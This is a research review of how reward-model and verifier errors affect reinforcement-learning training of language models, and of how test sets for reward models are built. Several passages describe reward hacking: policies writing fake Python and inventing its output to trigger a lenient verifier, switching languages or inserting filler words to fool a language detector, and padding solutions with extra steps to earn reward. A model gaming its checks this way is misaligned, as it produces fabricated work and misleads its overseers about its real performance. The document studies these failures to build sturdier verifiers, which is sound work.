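Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though a reward chosen by coin toss has a *J* of zero and should teach the policy nothing. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer set of competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

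Researchers disagree about the cause of the gain. Shao and colleagues, who reported it, attribute it to clipping, which gives the probabilities of likely tokens more room to increase than those of unlikely ones and so strengthens the policy's existing behaviours. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards.

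Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models cannot explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A prompt can evidently bring out useful behaviour that some random updates then strengthen.

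Whichever explanation is right, a higher benchmark score after training does not prove that the reward model could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A run with random rewards is a fairer baseline than the untrained policy.

### Wrong answers the policy already favours

Random flips don't closely resemble the errors of a reward model that shares the policy's misconceptions. Suppose someone wrongly recorded 42 as the reference answer to Tim's problem. Correct solutions would always fail, and only solutions with the mistake that leads to 42 would pass. The policy already makes that mistake often, so it would easily earn the reward.

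Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied labels of this kind, starting from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong. They inspected 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used a stronger language model and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with labels that were actually wrong. Earlier claims that models learn well from entirely wrong labels were therefore based partly on data with correct labels.

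Training the same model on these labels with GRPO left it 9.0 points below a policy trained on correct labels on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points below on other competition problems. A policy rewarded only for putting an answer in a box did about as well as the model trained on these labels. The gap to the policy trained on correct labels grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and no level of error was harmless.

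The policy's average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because its own mistakes were easier to reproduce than correct solutions. A developer who had only the reward curve would have preferred the worse run. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. One corrects for a known error rate, and it failed even when given the true rate.

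These results differ less from those of Lv and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Inverting the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, while a wrong label rewards only the answers that match the label. This may be why training failed completely when rewards were inverted for half of the questions but declined only gradually as wrong labels increased. Zhu and Kang object that random inversion is unrealistic, since a rule that compares answers makes the same error every time it sees the same answer. Many reward models also repeat their errors in this way, so the objection applies to them too.

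The theory based on *J* does not fully explain this experiment. If every label is wrong, TPR is zero and *J* cannot be positive on any problem, so the policy should get worse. With a single attempt per problem, it did slightly better than before training, probably because it had learned to present its answers properly. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, because it had concentrated on the answers it already gave most often and lost some of the correct ones it used to reach occasionally.

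Human mistakes can have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors the policy can exploit

The random-error theory leaves out verifiers that consistently accept the same mistake. In the problem where 95% of solutions were wrong, the verifier had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and incorrect solutions had an average advantage of −0.06. If the verifier always accepts one particular misreading, which makes up 30% of the incorrect solutions, and rejects every other mistake, the FPR is still 0.3 and *J* is still 0.6. But the misreading now has an advantage of +1.43 every time, more than the correct solutions' average of +1.21.

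The correct solution and the misreading both gain probability at first, while the other mistakes lose it. The misreading gains faster because it is more common and better rewarded, and it eventually displaces the correct solution. As the misreading replaces the other mistakes, the FPR rises from 0.3 towards 1 and *J* falls from 0.6 towards −0.1, even though the verifier has not changed. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but a developer who measures *J* before training learns only its starting value.

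Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested exploitable errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a task of adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program supplied the correct answers, so they could add one artificial error at a time and track true accuracy throughout. They trained each policy for up to 500 updates, then tested it on 500 new problems.

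| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong solutions at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct solutions at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct solutions that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
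| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, although OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after training with random rejections. Rejecting a common format also caused only delay, since the policy could drop the format and keep learning. When a more extreme test rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses.

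Learning plateaus when the policy finds an easy way to pass every time. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong solution by about update 50. Training then had almost no signal left to move the policy from nearly correct solutions to correct ones.

The collapse with "python" is a harder problem for the theory. The verifier still accepted every correct solution, so its TPR was 1 and *J* could never fall below zero, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. The policy wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and then made up the output. For the example above, it answered about −33.05 instead of 79.637. With "Certainly", by contrast, it opened with that word and then mostly calculated correctly.

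A trigger therefore matters because of the behaviour that comes with it. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the trigger's conditional advantage. They took the untrained policy's outputs that contain the trigger and averaged the advantage they would have under a perfect verifier. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than others. They then trained policies with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, four of which illustrate the pattern.

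| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat its instructions without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase when adding |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |

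Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. Rare ones tended to disappear, because correct solutions earned the same reward and replaced them. Triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Each phrase was tested in one training run, on simple arithmetic.

A verifier with a lower error rate can still train a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted them only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. This verifier started with fewer false positives but produced a worse policy, apparently because it pushed every estimate in the same direction. When they made the "python" error apply only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it, and training was close to normal.

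Which errors can be exploited also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned model, already trained to follow requests, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not affect it. However, it did worse than they did with the near-miss verifier, collapsing at most tolerances, perhaps because it could produce nearly correct answers from the start. A test that uses one policy's solutions can therefore miss errors that another policy would exploit.

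When a perfect verifier was used for one update in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued still learned, but later. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and needed the perfect verifier for every second update to avoid collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct working.

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, so their experiments show the effects an exploitable error can have but not how common such errors are in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi list several cases in which policies found such errors in language-model judges on their own.

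### When the policy earns reward for extra steps

A policy can also exploit the way training combines a reward model's scores, as in the padded solutions that Gao and colleagues found. Measuring the error rate on individual steps would not have revealed that problem, because many of the filler steps did score low.

They proposed two ways to fix it. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold *c* from each step's score *s* and replaces any positive result with zero:

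$$r = \min(s - c,\ 0)$$

In their example of a padded solution, useful-looking steps scored 0.93 or more, and three filler steps scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. If the raw scores are summed, the filler adds 0.45 to the policy's reward. With a threshold of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the high-scoring steps add nothing and the filler lowers the reward by 1.05. A filler step that scores above the threshold also adds nothing, so padding can no longer raise the reward.

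The second fix, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drops the score of the last step. When training adds up these differences, the intermediate scores cancel, so a solution does not get a higher total reward just for having more steps. Gao and colleagues found that both methods stabilised training on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Adding an outcome reward model's score to the reward for a correct answer did no visible harm, but it did not improve on the correct-answer reward alone. This is probably because an outcome reward model only estimates whether the answer is correct, and the training already had that information. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that have no reference answer, where the reward model has to supply the whole signal.

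### False positives that did not spread

Some persistent errors are much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors of a real set of unit tests. Each task in MBPP has about three tests, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version of the dataset adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks, with rewards from either the original tests or the extra ones, using five random seeds and 400 updates. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of policies on new tasks. The main comparisons were registered before the data was collected.

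The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the resulting policies were only 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and judged about 48% of the programs to be wrong, so the false positives were not just disputes about what a task required.

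The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors do not average out as random ones do. But the policy showed no sign of learning to exploit them. The share of false positives was close to its long-run level within the first few updates and did not grow, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. In two other model families, the share of false positives stayed flat or fell.

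Unlike the "python" trigger, these errors had no common feature. A policy can write "python" on every problem, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually no help with another. In the largest group of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single mistake to reinforce. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither study tested it by varying how widely an error could be reused.

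The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and Zhang does not extend it to larger models or longer training. A stronger policy might find a shortcut that works across many tasks. In these runs, a check that took little compute predicted before training which tasks would get the most false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training. But the check could not have predicted how little damage the false rewards would do.

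## How is a test set of correct and incorrect solutions built?

A test set for a reward model contains problems, solutions, and labels marking which solutions are correct. The set is useful only if a reward model has to judge correctness to score well. If the correct solutions are also the shorter ones, or all come from one author, a reward model can score well without checking any mathematics.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test set in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. One of the problems they used as an example, from MATH, is to find the smallest positive *k* that makes 240*k* a perfect cube. Every exponent in a perfect cube's prime factorisation is a multiple of three, and 240 = 2⁴ × 3 × 5, so *k* must be 2² × 3² × 5² = 900.

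### Problems, solutions and labels

The problems need checkable answers and should resemble those the policy will train on. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses problems with reference answers from 41 existing sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. A language model sorted the problems by whether the answer was a number, an expression, a multiple-choice option or text. The benchmark leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, where reward models matter more.

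Difficulty also limits which problems can be used, because models must produce both correct and incorrect solutions to each one. For a test set on code, Kim and colleagues wanted three correct and three incorrect programs per problem and dropped every problem that did not yield all six. A rule like this favours problems of medium difficulty, so the results may not carry over to problems that the policy almost never solves.

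The next step is to sample solutions, preferably from many models. Yan and colleagues had each of 22 models answer 8,000 questions once, which gave 176,000 solutions. A developer who already knows which policy will be trained should also sample from it, because the errors a reward model misses depend on which model wrote the solution.

People could not label all 176,000 solutions, so Yan and colleagues first had the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct mark them as correct or wrong. For each question, they kept two solutions it had marked correct and two it had marked wrong. At least two people then judged each solution, and another annotator settled disagreements. When Yan and colleagues later tested the same Llama model as a judge, its verdicts matched the final labels only 83% of the time, so about one label in six would have been wrong without the human check.

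The set has 1,000 questions, 250 for each type of answer, and each question has one correct and one incorrect solution. Half of the 2,000 solutions are therefore correct, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. Solutions are labelled by whether they agree with the reference answer, so the set does not test whether a reward model can spot a flawed positive, which is a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

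Unit tests can label code solutions as correct or incorrect. Kim and colleagues ran programs from five models against the tests in HumanEvalPack, a collection of programming problems. The labels can be wrong when the tests miss errors, as with the false positives Zhang found on MBPP.

### When style gives the answer away

The widely used RewardBench shows how a test set can fail even if its labels are right. In its mathematics section, people wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones. The human solution to the 240*k* problem takes two lines, while GPT-4's takes eight numbered steps written in the first person. GPT-4 factors 240 correctly but miscounts the 2s and arrives at 225. A reward model could tell these two solutions apart without checking the arithmetic. Across the set, the human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-generated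 ones 407, because people skip steps they can do in their heads.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to replace RewardBench's mathematics part. A language model rewrites the human solution step by step, and the reward model has to score the result above nine wrong solutions from several models. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models that score above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics part mostly score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

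The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues changes one part of the design at a time to show how each change affects the scores. The last column gives accuracy on MATH-500 when the reward model picks the best of 64 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model | Human solution vs GPT-4's | Rewritten solution vs GPT-4's | Rewritten vs one from mixed models | Rewritten vs all nine from mixed models | Best-of-64 accuracy |
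|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 68.9% | 20.1% | 39.4% |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 7.0% | 26.2% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 59.4% | 52.8% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8% | 38.8% | 60.9% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | |

The oasst model's score fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when only the wording of the correct solutions changed, so it had been judging by something other than the mathematics. It did no better than guessing when the wrong solutions came from a mix of models. The Skywork model was unaffected by the rewording but lost 29 points when models other than GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions, probably because it had learned to recognise something about GPT-4's wrong solutions.

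The flaw also gave good reward models low scores. The Qwen process reward model scored only 66.4% on the human and GPT-4 pairs, but 88.9% on pairs where neither solution had a distinctive style. A developer choosing by scores on the human and GPT-4 pairs would have picked the oasst model instead, and got a best-of-64 accuracy of 26.2% rather than 52.8%.

Rewriting the correct solutions only partly solves the problem. In the 240*k* example, the rewritten version still has two lines and nearly the same wording as the original. Kim and colleagues found that the rewritten solutions were still much shorter overall than GPT-4's. Drawing the correct and incorrect solutions from the same models, as Liu and colleagues did for RM-Bench, is safer. A developer can check for leftover differences in length by always choosing the solution with fewer tokens. If this gets far more than half of the pairs right,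 the set needs more work.

Developers face the same problem when they improvise a test. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, needed a reward model to select training data. They had several candidates score both a model's answer to each GSM8K problem and the dataset's own solution, and counted how often a wrong answer scored higher. The best candidate, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, made this mistake 3.11% of the time, and 2.76% of the time on a sample of 4,919 harder problems.

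That figure may look so low because it is a share of all problems, including those the model solved. In that case, if the model solved about 76% of them, as the one Dokmeci and colleagues later trained did, the reward model overrated about 13% of the wrong answers. A preference for the model's writing style or the dataset's would also change the result. Dokmeci and colleagues recorded how often a *correct* answer from the model outscored the dataset's solution, which makes it possible to check for such a preference. A reward model that judged only by style would prefer the model's answers equally often whether they were right or wrong.

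### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

RewardMATH's low scores come partly from its stricter rule. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent. The probability that it ranks the correct solution above all nine wrong ones is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

The reward model is no worse at judging solutions, but its score has dropped from 90% to 39%.

Real errors are not independent, because all nine comparisons involve the same correct solution. If that solution gets a high score, it tends to win all nine. For example, if all ten solutions get random scores, the correct one comes first 10% of the time. If each comparison were instead decided by a separate coin toss, it would win all nine only about 0.2% of the time. The table below applies the independence formula to the pair accuracies above.

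| Reward model | Accuracy against one | Prediction for nine, if independent | Actual accuracy against nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.9% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 75.1% | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 3.5% | 20.1% |

The Skywork model's fall from 97.8% to 20.1% therefore has two causes. Removing the clues in GPT-4's writing lowered its score to 68.9%, and the stricter rule caused the rest of the fall. Only the first drop is evidence that RewardBench overrated the model. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoided the stricter rule by using one randomly chosen wrong solution out of the nine for each of RewardMATH's 483 problems, so the score for guessing is 50% again.

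The stricter rule is still useful, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both expose a reward model to many wrong solutions, and a single overrated one can outscore the correct ones. The rule must also specify how to score ties. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most language-model judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH because they gave all ten solutions the same rating. A second, less strict measure, mean reciprocal rank, scores each problem 1 if the correct solution ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, ⅓ if third, and so on, then averages these scores over the problems.

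Kim and colleagues also tested which designs give scores that agree with the effects of optimising against a reward model. They used each of 14 reward models to choose among up to 1,024 solutions per problem, and measured the degree of overoptimisation, which is how far the model's scores diverged from true accuracy as the number of solutions grew. The table gives the *r*² between this measure and the test scores, which is the share of the variation between reward models that the two have in common.

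| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| One, human | One, GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten | One, GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten | One, mixed models | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten | Three, mixed models | 0.92 |
| One, rewritten | Nine, mixed models | 0.94 |
| Three, mixed models | Three, mixed models | 0.94 |

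Most of the improvement comes from varying who wrote the wrong solutions. Using three wrong solutions instead of one helps further, but increasing the number to nine adds very little. Rewriting one wrong solution in three styles does not have the same effect, because all three versions contain the same mistake.

These figures probably overstate the advantage of the better designs. Kim and colleagues built the test sets from MATH-500 and measured overoptimisation on the same 500 problems, so a reward model that happens to do well on those problems does well on both measures. The differences between reward models were also smaller in training. When they used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter policy against ten of the reward models, its accuracy on MATH-500 ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% for best-of-64 across all 14. The oasst model was again the worst, and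 the Qwen model had the best PPO result.

On code, the version with three correct and three incorrect programs agreed better with best-of-16 results than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. The comparison used nine reward models, and its best-of-16 problems came from a different collection.

### Choosing wrong solutions that are hard to reject

A hard negative is a wrong solution that a reward model is likely to score highly. For the 240*k* problem, WizardMath, a small mathematics model, wrote eight steps about exponents and then gave the answer 3, which does not follow from them. GPT-4o answered 450. Its solution correctly required the exponents to be multiples of three, but raised 2⁴ only to 2⁵ instead of 2⁶. A reward model that rejects WizardMath's solution may well accept GPT-4o's.

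The score can depend heavily on which model wrote the wrong solutions. With the same rewritten correct solutions, the internlm model ranked 87.5% of pairs correctly when Qwen1.5-7B had written the wrong ones, but only 52.2% when the larger Gemma2-27B had. The Qwen process reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 69.8%. This fits the finding in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. A ranking accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which models wrote the wrong solutions. A test built from a weak model's mistakes will overrate a reward model meant for a strong policy.

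A mixture of models is a better source of wrong solutions than only the model whose errors are hardest to detect, because one model's mistakes cover too few of the ways a solution can go wrong. In the comparison with overoptimisation, wrong solutions from a mixture gave an *r*² of 0.82, against 0.68 for Qwen1.5-7B alone and 0.50 for Gemma2-27B alone.

Another way to find hard items is to look for disagreement between reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) starts with a large unlabelled pool and two reward models. It selects the pair of responses on which the models' preferences differ most, then repeats the search, taking into account the pairs already chosen. This saves labelling effort because a pair that both models rank the same way cannot show which model is better. But it also misses any mistake that both models make.

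Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench-Hard from solutions that language models disagreed about. They generated about 1.45 million solutions with 18 open models and had five strong language models judge them against the reference answers. They kept solutions on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these for people to label, and obtained 1,000 usable items. Of these, 709 are wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers.

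This mix makes the scores easy to misread. A verifier that rejected every solution would score 70.9% on the hard set, close to GPT-4o's 72.6%. Math-verify, a program that compares answers by rule, rose from 67.0% on the balanced set to 76.0% on the hard one, probably because it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers.

The selection also lowers the scores of the five judges used to make it. They split three to two on every item, so at most three of them can be right about any one solution, and their average cannot be much above 60%. It was 60.6%, and the small excess is presumably due to variation between runs. The two best judges, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, both scored 87.9% but took no part in the selection, so their lead over the five is partly an artefact. Selecting hard items with models that are not being tested would make the comparison fairer.

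### Testing with the information available in training

Whether the verifier is given the reference answer matters as much as which solutions are in the test. Yan and colleagues tested 12 language-model judges on the balanced set with and without the reference answer. Eleven scored 5.6 to 19.0 points lower without it. The twelfth, the 1-billion-parameter Llama, scored below chance either way.

| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
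|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |

When a judge is given the reference answer, it mostly has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The judges still made mistakes when an answer listed several values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. When a judge isn't given the reference answer, it has to work out whether the answer is correct. Results on one task don't predict results on the other, so a developer should test a reward model with only the information it will have during training.

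Yan and colleagues also tested six reward models that are not given a reference answer. For each question, the models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The best model chose the correct solution 78.0% of the time. Four of the six scored between 62.4% and 69.6% on this test, although they had scored between 88.5% and 93.3% on RewardBench.

To test whether VerifyBench scores matter in practice, Yan and colleagues used GRPO with five different verifiers to train the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. Four of the verifiers were language models that were given the reference answer and had VerifyBench accuracies of 61.0%, 81.1%, 92.0% and 94.8%. The fifth was math-verify. The two most accurate verifiers produced significant gains on three sets of mathematics problems. Weaker verifiers produced smaller gains, and Yan and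 colleagues warn that such verifiers "may even degrade the model's capability".

It would be a mistake to read a pass mark between 81% and 92% into this. The experiment used one small policy and few judges, which differ in more than their accuracy. But it does raise a question for the theory of random errors. Half of the VerifyBench items are correct, so accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, and Youden's index follows directly:

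$$J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

This gives 0.22 for the weakest judge and 0.62 for the next. If the judges' errors were random, both judges should still have improved the policy, but more slowly. If the policy gets worse, that would suggest either that it learned to exploit the judges' errors or that the judges are less accurate on its solutions than on those in VerifyBench.

### Auditing the labels and separating the data

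Mistakes in the labels limit how well any reward model can score. If a share *e* of the pairs have their labels reversed at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of *a* will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the labels are reversed, a perfect reward model scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Label errors therefore lower scores most at the top of the scale, where developers are choosing between good reward models.

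The mathematics part of RewardBench draws on PRM800K, and the RewardMATH project page cites findings that about 20% of that dataset's annotations are wrong. If the same share of RewardBench's pairs had reversed labels, a reward model that judged only by correctness would score about 80%, and a score above 95% would have to depend on something besides correctness. The pairs may well have fewer errors than the dataset as a whole, but they would need to be checked to confirm this.

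An audit of the labels can start with the items on which good reward models disagree with the label, since some of those labels may be mistakes like the ones Zhu and Kang found. But correcting only these items would bias the test towards the reward models used to select them, because labelling mistakes that match those models' own mistakes would remain. Auditing a random sample as well gives an estimate of the overall error rate.

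The test problems also have to be kept out of the reward model's training data. A reward model that has learned that a problem's answer is 900 can reject solutions that give 225 or 450 without checking their working, so it will score better on the test than on new problems. The data has to be split by problem rather than by solution, because a different solution to the same problem reveals the same answer.

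To find overlaps between test problems and the data used to fine-tune its mathematics models, *AceMath* first normalises the text and strips irrelevant punctuation. It then removes any problem that shares a run of 13 tokens with a test problem and also has a common subsequence covering more than 60% of its length. The same filter would work for a reward model's training data, but it can miss reworded problems, which are common in mathematics datasets. For example, MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples all derive from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and Dokmeci and colleagues were left with 13,929 after removing duplicates.

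Developers of public reward models often do not publish all of their training data, and without it nobody else can run such a filter. New problems are safer in that case. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts because taking them from existing benchmarks risks contamination.

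## Can the reward model tell sound reasoning from a lucky answer?

Most of the test sets described so far label solutions by their final answers, so they cannot show whether a reward model rejects solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Testing this requires labels for the reasoning itself, which cost far more than labels for answers.

### How common are flawed positives?

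Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be right, but the same method wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2. The first calculation is an example from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), which studied a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after PPO training on final-answer rewards. Four annotators with mathematical training checked four solutions to each of 170 problems. The team then sorted the solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning into six kinds.

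| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, when the answer is *x* = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that *n*² + *n* is always even |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be |
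| Irrelevant error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question wants the absolute value |
| Miracle step | Writes *x* = 1003 after some confused working, with no justification |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division, but a solution that relies on a miracle step would earn no marks. Any single rate of flawed positives therefore depends on how strict the grader is.

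The team suspected that miracle steps come from memory. They made the policy answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the solutions with miracle steps and 63% of the other flawed positives. This fits the idea that the policy had seen the answers before, but 64 is a generous number of guesses, and the team describe the link as only a correlation.

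They also measured Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions is correct. The standard version checks only the final answer, while the verified version also requires sound reasoning, as judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7%, or eight problems. The gap between the standard and verified rates was 31.2 percentage points.

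Gemini's errors make the verified figures hard to interpret. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that human annotators judged sound (17%) and accepted 9 of the 304 they judged flawed (3%). With one attempt per problem, these errors make the verified rate too low. With 1,024 attempts, they can make it too high, because one mistaken acceptance is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy produced 100 flawed positives on a problem and Gemini's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of them about 95% of the time.

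Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are much more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions from twelve language models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH. The figures were 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half the solutions rewarded by a rule that checks only the final answer would contain flawed reasoning, even if the rule never misread an answer.

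Better models are less likely to reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Miracle Steps* tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems for which all of its small policy's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the paper selected problems that invite lucky answers.

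### Does rewarding the answer favour sound reasoning anyway?

Sound reasoning should reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding correct answers may indirectly favour sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a simplified version of GRPO. Let α be the probability that a solution with sound reasoning has the correct answer, and β the same probability for a solution with unsound reasoning. Checking the answer is then an imperfect test of the reasoning, with a true positive rate of α and a false positive rate of β. As in the theory of Rad and colleagues, training favours sound reasoning if Youden's index, here α − β, is positive.

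Suppose 10% of a policy's solutions are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other 90% are unsound and reach it one time in ten. Then 19% of all solutions receive the reward, and nearly half of the rewarded solutions are unsound. Sound solutions still have an advantage of +2.06, while unsound ones average −0.23.

But β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning. If 5% of the policy's solutions recall the answer from earlier training and are always right, they also have an advantage of +2.06, so the reward does not favour working out an answer over remembering it. A reliable shortcut like this is an exploitable error that the theorem does not rule out.

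Wen, Liu and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning and a correct answer, the trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Solutions that the judge wrongly accepted could inflate the scores when the number of attempts is large, as in the *Miracle Steps* study.

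Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used another language model as the judge and found that 20% to 40% of correct answers from three models came from flawed reasoning. When they trained one of the models with rewards for final answers, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed close to 30%.

The two findings are compatible. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still come from flawed reasoning, correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 14% to 42% of all solutions, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 6% to 18%. The policy reasons soundly more often, but its unsound reasoning also leads to the right answer more often. Assuming that sound reasoning always does, β, the share of unsound solutions that reach the right answer, rises from 7% to 31%. Wen, Liu and colleagues expected β to fall during training.

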